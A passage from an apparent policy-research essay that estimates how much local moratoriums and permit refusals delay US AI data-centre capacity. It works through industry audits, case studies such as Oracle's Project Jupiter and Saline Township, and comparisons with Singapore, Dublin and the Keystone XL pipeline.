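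The result is 7.5% of the capacity under local restrictions, or 11% with New York included. The 2.3 GW of delayed capacity is 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2027. That share is probably a little too high, since some of the delayed capacity may have been due after 2027.

By the delay formula, 2.3 GW is about 17 days of growth if the industry adds 50 GW a year worldwide, as SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027. It is 34 days if only about 25 GW opens, as the investor Brad Gerstner expects, and about 40 days using TechInsights' estimate, which averages little more than 20 GW a year. SemiAnalysis has better evidence for its number than Gerstner, who called his a hunch. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show satellite images of 40 campuses, totalling more than 24 GW, that are in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027, and they track several hundred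 other sites at that stage.

Whichever forecast is right, the figure in days covers all the moratoriums together and does not subtract anything for replacement capacity or for research that continues with less compute. It also assumes that the delays last at least that many days. Three projects account for the whole figure, so nearly all of the roughly 300 moratoriums added nothing to the delay in this period.

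### How far to trust the audit

SemiAnalysis sells its forecast to investors, technology companies and equipment makers, and its articles partly advertise that forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss competing estimates as "vibe-coded" and direct readers to their own product. The firm still has an incentive to report delays, since it makes money by spotting them before others do, and customers who lost money on a bad forecast would presumably leave. But the list of projects is available only to subscribers, and the firm says it does not fully disclose its methods. An outsider can check each of Bommarito's entries but cannot check which three projects SemiAnalysis considers delayed, or why it cleared the others.

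The baseline is a deeper problem, because SemiAnalysis measures delay against its own forecast, which already leaves out projects it considers unlikely. Knuhtsen and colleagues say their numbers had accounted for the cancellations long before they made the news. If the firm had dropped a campus from its forecast in 2025 because it expected the county to refuse it, the audit would record no change when the county did so in 2026. Some of the omitted campuses would have opened if the counties had approved them. The audit therefore understates the overall effect of local opposition, though probably not by a large multiple, because many of the omitted projects also lacked money, power or a customer.

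For similar reasons, the audit misses projects that nobody proposed. If a company drops a county from its shortlist because of a moratorium there, no delay appears in the database. Most such companies will build somewhere else, so much of the effect that the audit misses is displacement.

The audit also came too early to find much delay from moratoriums, even if these were about to become very effective, because it covered data centres due in 2027. Most of those already had their permits by mid-2026, when trackers recorded a large wave of moratoriums. A pause adopted in June 2026 will mostly affect buildings due in 2028 or later, and Barkin and colleagues say most of what they expect in 2028 had not started construction by November. They still stood by the September conclusion, but were more worried about state-level restrictions than before.

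The firm's more recent statements are a little less reassuring. In mid-November it lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists delays to 5.8 GW of US data-centre capacity among the reasons, along with slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter financing. The delayed capacity is about two and a half times the 2.3 GW in the audit, but it is unclear how much of the delay is due to permits, so the new figure should not simply replace the earlier one.

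The Economist also cited the 2.3 GW figure but took it from SemiAnalysis, so this is not independent confirmation. The best independent check is Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), which uses the consultancy's own project forecasts. Rystad expects pauses to delay about 1 GW nationwide if Texas does not impose another freeze. This estimate is even lower than SemiAnalysis's and dates from late November, about two months after the audit.

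Rystad also shows why the pauses affect so little capacity. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built, only 16% still needs an approval. Slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. On Rystad's figures, this is more than 20 GW, about twenty times as much as the pauses affect.

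These figures are hard to reconcile with the Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned US data centres. If only 16% of the capacity that will be built still needs approval, moratoriums that exempt approved projects cannot delay 45% of it. The 45% makes more sense as a share of all announced projects, or as a worst case in which many states impose moratoriums at once.

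Rystad and SemiAnalysis share some limitations. Both sell forecasts to the industry, both discount speculative projects before measuring any delay, and neither can observe projects that developers never proposed. Their agreement is good evidence that moratoriums have delayed few projects that were already well advanced, but weaker evidence about projects that were at an early stage in 2026.

### What values of p the evidence supports

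The audit implies an average p of around 0.1 for the capacity inside a typical local moratorium's boundary. Most projects have a p close to zero, because they already have their permits or will not need them until the pause is over, but the three that SemiAnalysis considers delayed have a p close to one.

The same value should not be used for a vote on a particular project. When a county board refuses a rezoning, it is by definition ruling on the project's site and on an approval the project needs at that moment. The remaining uncertainty is whether the project would have been built if the board had said yes.

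Rystad's totals suggest that developers will build roughly two-thirds of the capacity they have announced for 2027 and 2028, but only about a quarter of what they have announced for 2029 and 2030. Rystad expects them to build 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for all four years, including 49 GW of the 191 GW announced for the last two. Subtracting leaves 72 GW of the 109 GW announced for the first two.

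But a county can hardly refuse a data centre that is already being built. About 55 GW of the 109 GW, or half, is under construction. If all of that opens, Rystad expects only about 17 GW of the remaining 54 GW to open, a little under a third. The chance that an unstarted project would have gone ahead is therefore about 0.3 for 2027 and 2028, and somewhat lower for the two years after. If some of the data centres under construction never open, the chance for unstarted projects is higher.

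If p is 0.3, refusing a randomly chosen 1 GW campus removes about two days of growth from an industry that adds 50 GW a year, before accounting for displacement. The true value of p could be higher, because Rystad's forecast already allows for some refusals by boards, or lower, because some projects would have opened late for other reasons.

Public information about an individual project can justify a p far from 0.3. A proposal with no customer, no power and no equipment on order should have a p near zero. A financed campus that has everything except one permit should have a p near one, provided that no other body is about to refuse it. Few projects are so clear-cut. For example, a state air permit, a right-of-way for a gas pipeline and a federal review all held up Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, at the same time.

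Even a company's own account of a delay may not show how much of it was due to permits. In late 2024, Core Scientific, which builds data centres for CoreWeave, planned to start delivering capacity by the middle of 2025 at sites that included a campus in Denton, Texas. It later reported permit problems, which it said it had resolved, and a redesign for a new generation of Nvidia chips. By the summer of 2025 it was blaming weather and construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also contributed. Satellite images from the end of October showed several buildings without cooling equipment, so the 250 MW promised for the end of 2025 was clearly going to be late. Dealing with permits took some time, but because several of these problems overlapped, nobody outside the company can tell whether faster permits would have led to an earlier opening.

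## Case studies of contested AI campuses

SemiAnalysis's audit gives a total for delayed capacity, but outsiders cannot tell from it which decision delayed a particular campus. To find out, a researcher has to follow one project at a time, a method social scientists call process tracing. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of events that led to an outcome and asks at each step what else could have caused it.

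For a late data centre, this means dating every approval and delivery the campus needed, then asking whether it would have opened earlier if one decision had gone the other way. Some evidence can only rule out an explanation. For example, a developer with no customer and no equipment on order was probably not waiting for a permit. An internal schedule showing finished generators standing idle until a regulator signs would come close to proving that the permit caused the delay. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the permit was not the cause.

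Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to run for OpenAI, suits this method well because its developers had to file papers with state or federal regulators at almost every step.

### Project Jupiter's permits and pipeline

The campus is at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, near the Mexican border. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) gives its size as 2.45 GW, without specifying whether this is IT power or whole-site power. On 19 September 2025, the county commissioners approved the $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds that the developers wanted, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). In New Mexico such bonds work mainly as a property-tax break. The approval required that the project not affect other customers' electricity rates, and the developers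 planned to generate their own power on site. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center has sued the county, claiming that the meeting broke the state's open-meetings law.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct what happened next from regulatory filings. The original design had two gas-turbine plants, and the New Mexico Environment Department, the state's air regulator, received the applications for them on 17 November 2025. The developers asked for caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, both just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. The department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and told the developers in December that it could not enforce caps so close to the threshold. It accepted the applications as complete in January. On 23 March 2026 it postponed its target decision date from 22 April to 21 July and ordered a public hearing, citing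 about 7,155 public comments and the developers' intention to amend their applications.

The developers may not have been able to get the turbines anyway. One application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase", at a time when buyers faced waits of several years. On 27 April Oracle withdrew both applications and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and Oracle expected the Bloom cells to emit only about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. But the cells still needed a gas supply, which the campus had no pipeline to deliver.

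The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed to have a pipeline in service by 15 August 2026, and in January it asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, for fast-track approval. On 20 March the State Land Office, which manages land that New Mexico holds in trust, refused to let the pipeline cross that land. In April FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the project. Transwestern did not fix this within the allowed 30 days, so on 15 May FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no workable alternative existed. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029. On 10 June Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

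The 2029 forecast may be too pessimistic. In August, after the state land commissioner had twice refused the route, the pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, told FERC that it expected a delay to 2027 (KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*, 2026). FERC's staff have since concluded that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to the West Virginia attorney general's office, which leads a twelve-state coalition supporting the project (WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*). New Mexico's attorney general objects that the staff left out the data centre's own emissions. If FERC approves the pipeline, federal law allows Energy Transfer to obtain a right-of-way through the courts, even across state land, so the Land Office's refusal may only delay the project.

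### What was holding up the campus by autumn

KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 more than 4,000 workers were on the site and the buildings were nearly finished but had no power. Construction of the fuel-cell plant had not started because the developers were waiting for the air permit. Process tracers look for this kind of evidence because it shows that permits were holding up work on a project that had a customer, money and buildings.

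The permit proceeding was also delayed. The state Supreme Court halted it on 23 August after environmental groups complained of a lack of due process. The court unanimously lifted its stay in mid-September (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). New modelling requested by the department then showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the developers had calculated. On 15 October, Oracle announced another redesign, which it said would cut greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 to 5.7 million tons a year (KANW, *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions*, 2026). The department's lawyers complained about "material revisions at this late stage". In November, the department and the developers asked to cancel the hearing planned for December (KRWG, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). The decision will probably fall to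 the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data-centre development on her first day in office.

Oracle had meanwhile sent the developer a force majeure notice, which Bloomberg reported on 24 September. A force majeure clause excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. Wheatley explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date, and was not trying to leave the deal. The company said publicly that the project remained on schedule.

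The notice shows that Oracle considered a delay likely enough to protect itself against one. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Oracle can use the clause only if the delay is outside its control. Oracle therefore has a financial reason to blame regulators and the pipeline, and no reason to mention its own redesigns.

### How much of Jupiter's delay was local

If SemiAnalysis is right, the first delivery will come at least 18 months later than Oracle promised in June, and at least two years later than the original plan, which had the power plants operating by the end of 2026. But the county, the only local government involved, approved the project. The decisions that delayed it came from a state air regulator, a state land office, a state court and a federal commission. Residents' opposition had its effect through state proceedings, where thousands of comments helped bring about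 a public hearing.

It is also hard to attribute the delay to any single decision. If the State Land Office had approved the route in March, the pipeline would still have lacked the historic preservation sign-off, and the power plant would still have had no air permit. If the Environment Department had instead approved the fuel cells in the summer, they would have had no gas. Reversing either decision alone would probably have saved much less than 18 months.

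Even with both approvals, Oracle would have needed about 7,000 fuel cells. The news organisation Hunterbrook has questioned whether there is enough scandium, a rare metal used in Bloom's cells, for a project this large. A shortage of cells could therefore have caused some of the same delay, although nobody can test this until Bloom tries to deliver them.

The county regained some influence in October, when Oracle proposed a connection to the local utility, El Paso Electric, which the county could allow only by amending the terms of its bonds. Oracle wanted grid power for late construction work, first tests and emergency backup. It offered $600 million in additional benefits, which would bring the total value to the county to $1.38 billion by the company's count, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). The offer includes credits on electricity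 bills of $55 million a year for three years and $25 million a year for another fifteen. The commissioners were due to vote on 8 December. A refusal could hold up testing, but it would delay the opening only if the fuel-cell plant were otherwise ready in time.

When OpenAI announced its campus in Saline Township, Michigan, in October 2025, it had already announced six others, including Jupiter. The other campuses don't count as replacements for Jupiter, because OpenAI planned to have all of them as well. To make up for the loss of Jupiter, it would have to expand another campus beyond its original plan, speed one up, or rent more capacity than it had planned. There is no clear public evidence that it has done any of these because of Jupiter. That doesn't imply that OpenAI has suffered a loss so far. Oracle was not due to deliver Jupiter until 2027, so the delay cannot have slowed any model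 that OpenAI has already released.

For a worldwide industry that adds 50 GW a year, 2.45 GW is about 18 days of growth, before the delay formula's other adjustments. For OpenAI alone, it could be several months of growth. Both estimates are too high if Oracle would have opened the campus one building at a time.

### Saline Township, where the refusal lasted a month

Oracle and OpenAI are also the users of the 1,383 MW campus in Saline Township, where the board refused the rezoning but settled with the developer, Related Digital, a month later. The board's legal position was weak. Related Digital argued that the board had practised exclusionary zoning, and Michigan bars local governments from completely banning a lawful land use if suitable land exists and there is a demonstrated need, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data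 center* (2026).

The refusal probably did not delay the opening, because the dispute with the township was over before the state agencies had approved the power contracts and the air permit. The developer announced its financing in April 2026. At the ceremonial groundbreaking in June, the first part of the campus was due to start operating in early 2027, according to WVPE's *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* (2026). A court could still disrupt this schedule if it accepts the state attorney general's appeal against the power contracts.

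The township had more influence over the terms. Oracle wanted a 12-year, 50% tax abatement based on a valuation of $43 billion. The board instead based the abatement on the $4.8 billion named in the settlement, which leaves the township with more revenue. The board also added a clause that lets it reclaim the tax break if the project breaks its conditions.

Saline lost about a month, if anything, after the local body refused the project, while Jupiter may lose years even though the local body approved it. The most likely explanation is the power supply. The utility DTE Energy will supply all of Saline's power from existing resources and a new battery system that Oracle is paying for, according to Related Digital (2026). Jupiter needed a new power plant and a new pipeline, and each gave regulators and opponents several more chances to stop or slow the work. Support from the governor does not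 explain the difference, since New Mexico's governor signed an agreement with one of Jupiter's developers in February 2025 and Michigan's governor spoke at Saline's groundbreaking. Two campuses are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason not to treat a local vote as the main sign of whether a project will be late.

### Project Blue, where the city refused and the county did not

In August 2025 the Tucson City Council voted unanimously against any involvement with Project Blue, a 290-acre campus that Beale Infrastructure planned just outside the city. The council could refuse to annex the land or supply water, but Pima County controlled the zoning and was selling the site. ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward* reported that the county and Beale reached a new agreement in December and completed the sale on Christmas Eve.

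Beale's original plan would have cooled the computers with city water, which officials said would be treated wastewater in the long term. After the city's refusal, Beale switched to air cooling and a sealed water loop. In January 2026 the state's water department permitted two wells on the site, which can supply up to 96.5 acre-feet a year (about 31 million gallons). Beale expects to use only 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, apart from filling the loop, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. The city's refusal probably reduced the project's water use, though the remaining water will now come from the ground. The new design may use more electricity, because air cooling often does.

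The city also interrupted construction. In spring 2026 it discovered that Beale's contractor had obtained a city water meter and was trucking water to the site to control dust. The city revoked the meter, and the county's environmental department then cited the contractor for dust violations. Site work paused while the contractor looked for another water source.

About four months passed between the city's vote and the new agreement with the county. It's unclear how much of that time the project lost, since Beale also needed a power agreement, which the city, the state attorney general and local organisers have asked regulators to reconsider. In April 2026 Beale expected the campus to be operational in 2028 (KGUN 9, *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*). By December it said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish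 as data center proposals multiply*). The two statements are compatible, so the interruption in May may not have changed the schedule.

Beale also applied in October 2025 to build on two sites of about 300 acres each in nearby Marana, and the town council unanimously approved both three months later. KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward* reported that each will need an estimated 550 to 750 MW. That range is a reasonable guess for Project Blue too, since its site is a similar size. Beale is building Project Blue as well, so Tucson's refusal did not move one campus to Marana, even though the Marana campus came soon after it. The refusal may still have affected the total in some other way.

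Project Blue has a weaker link to frontier AI than the Oracle campuses do, because it is unclear who will use it and for what. Without a known user, nobody can say which company would have needed to find compute elsewhere.

### xAI, which did not wait for the permit

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, took a different approach at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 it brought in gas turbines and ran them before it had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits there, treated them as temporary equipment that did not need one. Environmental and civil rights groups disputed this reading of the law. The department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data centre had started operating.

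For Colossus 2, the company placed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the computers in Memphis. This put much of the site's power under Mississippi's air regulators, who also let temporary turbines run without a permit at first. Colossus 2 still became the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, so any delay from permits must have been short.

Local officials may have had more influence over the pace of frontier AI in this case than in the others. The company had most of its training compute in one area and few other places to put it at short notice. If the health department had required a permit before the turbines ran, the company could have lost several months, unless the utility had supplied more power or the company had rented compute. Officials decided whether the rule applied without a vote by an elected board, and trackers of refusals and moratoriums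 would not have counted the decision either way.

Running machines before applying for a permit is legally riskier for a company that has to borrow against a finished campus, and a regulator may still order the machines shut down. If the EPA classifies some truck-mounted turbines as mobile sources, other developers could copy the approach more easily. SpaceX has also begun to look at more distant sites. In November 2026 it proposed a data centre in Cochise County that would be Arizona's largest, according to Migoya (2026), in *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*.

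### How far the cases generalise

| Campus | Capacity | Time lost | Developer's next step | User's alternative supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | At least 18 months on SemiAnalysis's forecast; Oracle denies a delay | Fuel cells, further redesign, proposed grid connection | OpenAI's other campuses, which it had already planned to use |
| Saline Township | 1.38 GW | About one month, probably with no effect on the opening | Lawsuit and settlement | None needed |
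| Project Blue | Probably 0.55–0.75 GW | Up to four months of renegotiation; effect on the opening unclear | Agreement with the county, air cooling, wells | Unknown, because the user is unclear |
| Colossus 2 | 1.25 GW (IT power) | Little or none | Turbines in Mississippi | Few options at short notice |

In all four cases, the developer continued after a refusal or an obstacle by suing, changing the design, going to a different public body, or moving the power plant instead of the computers. None of this counts as displacement in the usual sense, because the campus stayed where it was. Low displacement can therefore occur alongside a small loss of capacity, if developers can often get round a refusal without leaving the site.

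But the average of the four delays would be a poor estimate of the delay at a typical contested campus. Reporters and researchers write about these projects because they are large, have well-known users and led to long fights. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose Jupiter as their main example of opposition slowing a funded project, and they consider such cases rare. A campus that wins its rezoning after one quiet hearing gets little coverage, and so does one whose developer gives up before applying. The developers in these cases could also pay for lawyers, new designs and, in Oracle's case, hundreds of millions of dollars in local benefits. A smaller company might have given up after the first refusal.

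Rare cases can still involve a lot of capacity. Jupiter alone is slightly larger than the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis found moratoriums were likely to delay. That total presumably excludes Jupiter, because none of the decisions that delayed it was a moratorium. Even an accurate audit of moratoriums can therefore miss a large part of the delay that permits cause.

To estimate a typical delay, a researcher would have to pick campuses at random from a list such as Epoch AI's and trace the uneventful ones as carefully as the contested ones. Many of those histories would probably have little to do with local politics, since, according to Rystad Energy's figures, slow construction delays far more capacity than pauses do.

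## Comparisons with earlier pauses and with other industries

Displacement (d) is harder to observe than a refusal because the replacement may open years later under a different owner. Most American moratoriums are too recent for anyone to have built a replacement. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin restricted data centres several years earlier, and economists have studied the same problem in the oil, coal and wind industries.

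### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because of the electricity they used. According to BeBeez, companies worked out that approvals had stopped when they could no longer get permits, and government agencies only acknowledged the pause in late 2020. The government lifted the pause in 2022 and had licensed 80 MW of new capacity by July 2023, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Singapore Ends Data Center Pause As It Seeks Sustainable Growth* (2023).

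Singapore added roughly 150 MW of data-centre capacity a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. If approvals had continued at that rate, the city would have approved about 450 MW during the three-year pause.

It is less clear how much Singapore's total capacity has grown. In 2021 the city had about 1,000 MW of IT power, according to a minister's answer to parliament in the Leader of the Opposition's *Steps to Reduce Carbon Footprint of Data Centres in Singapore* (2022). In February 2026 the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), put the total at more than 1,400 MW but did not specify whether this was IT power. If it was whole-site power, Singapore may have had nearly the same data centres in both years. Singapore has therefore added between almost nothing and about 100 MW a year since 2021, which is below its earlier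 pace in either case.

Much of the building moved to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore. Johor had 10 MW of data-centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By February 2024 the research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW. A market report cited by the Borneo Bulletin later put the figure at over 1,800 MW, plus 285 MW on the Indonesian island of Batam. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), attributes Johor's appeal to its closeness to Singapore, cheaper power and land, and overland cable links to the city.

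Dividing Johor's 1,500 MW by Singapore's missing 450 MW would give a d above three, but a share cannot exceed one. The result is too high partly because DC Byte's total includes sites under construction, sites that developers have only committed to, and early-stage plans. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2024) also links Johor's growth to the pause, but warns investors to scrutinise such announcements. Demand for computing also rose quickly worldwide after 2022, so Johor would probably have attracted some data centres even if Singapore had never stopped approving them. The pause may have affected the location of the region's boom more than its size.

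Singapore's pause on new data centres probably left the region with less new capacity than it would otherwise have had for about two years, before Johor more than made up for the loss. Projects that Singapore approved before the pause could still open in 2020 and 2021, so the missing capacity would have started to matter around 2021. Johor had hardly any capacity to offer then. The Singaporean company Keppel had completed a first data centre there in 2020, but the Chinese operator GDS broke ground on its large campus only in April 2022. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, so that campus could not have opened before the spring of 2023. Nobody seems to have published the yearly figures for the region's operating capacity that would be needed to confirm this.

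Data-centre development is still moving from Singapore to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW to new projects in 2026, far less than developers had asked for, and that the rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. Banks seem to agree, since a group of seven lent the developer DayOne another $3.67 billion in October to expand there, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026).

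But Johor has begun to refuse projects too. It rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, and slow grid connections now determine which projects open on time, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck*. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that the state has also banned two categories of water-intensive data centre and that its residents have held the country's first protests against the industry. Moving projects to Johor was easy while it had spare land and power and few objections, but will probably become harder as the land and power run out.

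Singapore is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Most of its data centres served cloud customers, who need their machines nearby so that websites and payments respond quickly. That left data-centre developers with few alternatives besides Johor and Batam. A company can train a model thousands of kilometres from its users, so it can choose from many more sites. On the other hand, the capacity Singapore lost in three years was less than half that of a single 1 GW training campus, and one site with a gigawatt of spare power is harder to find than ten with 45 MW each.

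### Amsterdam and Dublin

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped permitting new data centres in July 2019. After about a year, both ended the pause but limited how much data centres could grow and where. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted very large data centres nationwide, except in two areas in the north.

Google and Microsoft had already built large campuses in those northern areas before Amsterdam's pause, so their later growth there is poor evidence that the pause displaced them. Cheap land and offshore wind power gave them other reasons to build there rather than near the capital. The smaller data centres around Amsterdam, which connect many networks to one another, had more reason to stay and could often wait a year.

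Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin in about 2021 and did not expect to resume until 2028. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity use still rose from about 14% in 2021 to about 22% in 2024, probably because companies kept filling sites that already had connections. Some developers looked for gas connections to generate their own power. Under rules adopted at the end of 2025, new data centres can connect if they bring generation or storage to match their demand.

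Rising electricity use after the Irish pause does not imply that the restriction failed, since a restriction on new connections only begins to limit use once the existing connections are full. Replacement data centres are also harder to identify than in Singapore's case, because a developer refused in Dublin could choose among London, Frankfurt, Madrid, the Nordic countries and other locations, all of which were growing anyway. Neither the Dutch nor the Irish pause provides a good basis for a numerical estimate of d.

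### How researchers could measure displacement

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a pause from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Economists therefore usually compare the place that paused with similar places that did not. The simplest version, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison places from the change in the place with the pause. If a county's yearly additions fell by 80 MW after its moratorium, while those of similar counties rose by 20 MW, the estimated effect is a 100 MW reduction in yearly additions. The method assumes that without the moratorium the county would have followed the same trend as the others.

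Comparing places that pause permits with places that don't also assumes that the pause has no effect on the second group, which is false if projects move there. Suppose two neighbouring counties would each have added 100 MW, but one adopts a moratorium and its project moves next door. The first county then adds nothing and the second adds 200 MW, so the comparison gives a loss of 200 MW. The first county actually lost 100 MW, and the two counties together lost nothing.

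Using distant counties for comparison fixes the first of these errors if the project moved next door, but it measures only the local loss. To estimate d, a researcher must also measure the gain everywhere else and divide it by that loss. If projects usually move to a neighbouring county, comparing neighbours with counties farther away could reveal the gain. But a training campus may move to another state. A 500 MW project that could reappear in any of about 3,000 counties adds an average of 0.17 MW to each, which no statistical test would detect.

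Synthetic control is a more careful way to choose the comparison. It compares each affected place with a weighted average of unaffected places, chosen so that the average matches the affected place's past. Even a single place with an unusual history can then have a reasonable comparison. The method would suit AEP Ohio, a utility that stopped connecting new data centres until July 2025. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists this pause. A researcher could combine other utilities with similar earlier growth and measure how far AEP Ohio fell behind them.

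Because American counties adopted their moratoriums at different times, researchers can also compare a county that acted in 2026 with one that acts in 2027, until the second county's pause begins. Bommarito's inventory already supplies many of the dates. But counties do not adopt moratoriums at random. Some act because a developer has just arrived, so comparing them with counties that no developer has approached could make moratoriums appear to attract data centres. Others act although nobody wants to build there, and their moratoriums cannot affect capacity. A project refused in 2026 might not have opened before 2029, so researchers must either wait for data or study early signs such as building permits and grid requests.

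The last option is to compare close votes. A campus that loses 3–2 may be much like one that wins 3–2, so following both groups of developers would show how often the losers build elsewhere and how much later. However, members of a small board talk to one another and to the developer before they vote, so a 3–2 result can reflect a deal rather than chance. Developers who expect to lose also often withdraw before the vote. Still, tracking what each losing developer did next seems the most practical way to estimate d for individual companies.

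### What studies of data centres have measured so far

No published study seems to have used any of these designs to measure the effect of moratoriums or refusals on data-centre capacity. Economists have instead begun to measure how data centres affect the places that host them.

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) is the closest study in method. It compares 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024 with synthetic comparison counties built from about 3,040 counties that had none. Private employment in the host counties was 4 to 5% higher as a result. To check whether the jobs had merely moved, Bahar and Wright repeat the analysis for neighbouring counties and for whole commuting areas. Neighbours gained slightly, if anything, and employment in the commuting areas rose by 1.7%. A study of moratoriums would need to check in the same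 way whether data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts, had merely moved. According to a note on a Brookings summary, the two researchers revised their earlier findings after expanding the sample, so the results are not yet settled.

Bahar and Wright point out that few counties have the power lines and fibre a developer needs, so most are not realistic alternatives for a campus that has been refused a permit elsewhere.

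*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that data centres raise local employment and house prices, and later electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) includes a test for effects on neighbouring states. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) examines whether local power supply grows when data centres arrive. In the Northeast it grew less, which the study links to strict permitting, scarce land and an old grid. If that explanation is right, a campus that moves to the Northeast is likely to take power from another data centre, which lowers d for the industry. The study found no significant effect in the Midwest and South, perhaps because those regions had power to spare.

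Research on tax breaks indirectly measures how willing developers are to change states. Virginia's legislative auditor estimated in 2019 that 90% of data-centre construction in the state depended on its sales-tax exemption, and a report for the State of Georgia used the same figure. A developer who would leave Virginia over a sales tax must think another state is nearly as good, which suggests a high d. But Hill (2026), in a student working paper, contrasts the 90% with a rate of about 12% from broader research on business incentives. If the lower rate applies, most developers have stronger reasons than the tax break for choosing their sites.

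The two estimates differ too much to average. The lower one suggests that the second-best site is often noticeably worse, but it doesn't imply a low d, because a developer refused a permit cannot stay by paying more. More than a dozen states are now curtailing or rewriting their tax exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026), so developers' responses may provide better evidence.

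### Oil from Keystone XL and coal from Wyoming

Energy economists have argued about displacement for longer, and their basic model also applies to data centres. When blocked supply raises the price, other suppliers produce more and buyers use less, until the two responses together fill the gap. For a small loss of supply,

d = s ÷ (s + b)

where s is the percentage by which other suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and b is the percentage by which buyers cut their use. If other suppliers respond nine times as strongly as buyers, they replace 90% of the loss. d equals one only if buyers do not respond to the price at all or if other suppliers can expand without limit at the old price.

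Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's oil sands to American refineries. In its 2014 review, the US State Department estimated that the pipeline would add 1.3 to 27.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The department based this largely on its expectation that the oil would reach the market by other routes anyway, and it did not count any change in world oil consumption. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) added that step with a simple model of supply and demand. It found that each extra barrel from the oil sands would lower the world price enough to raise consumption by about 0.6 barrels. The other 0.4 would replace oil from elsewhere, so d is 0.4.

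In a reply to critics, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) explained that their estimate of the pipeline's effect ran from 0 to 110 million tonnes a year. The top of that range is about four times the State Department's maximum. The range is wide because of a separate uncertainty about how much oil would have stayed in the ground without the pipeline. This is p in the delay formula, and it can reduce the effect to zero whatever d is. Supporters of the pipeline called the paper irrelevant, according to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*. The researchers said they cared less about the exact numbers than about getting officials to consider the oil price at all. That is a reasonable aim for a simple model, because the 0.6 depends on guesses about how producers and drivers worldwide respond to prices, and oil exporters could offset some of the change by adjusting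 their output.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, a federal appeals court rejected the assumption that other mines would fully replace the coal from the Wyoming leases if they were denied. The leases involved far more than a marginal change in supply, since the two mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of all American coal (Briscoe 2017). The bureau conceded that coal from other mines would cost more, but it gave no data on how much those mines could produce or at what price.

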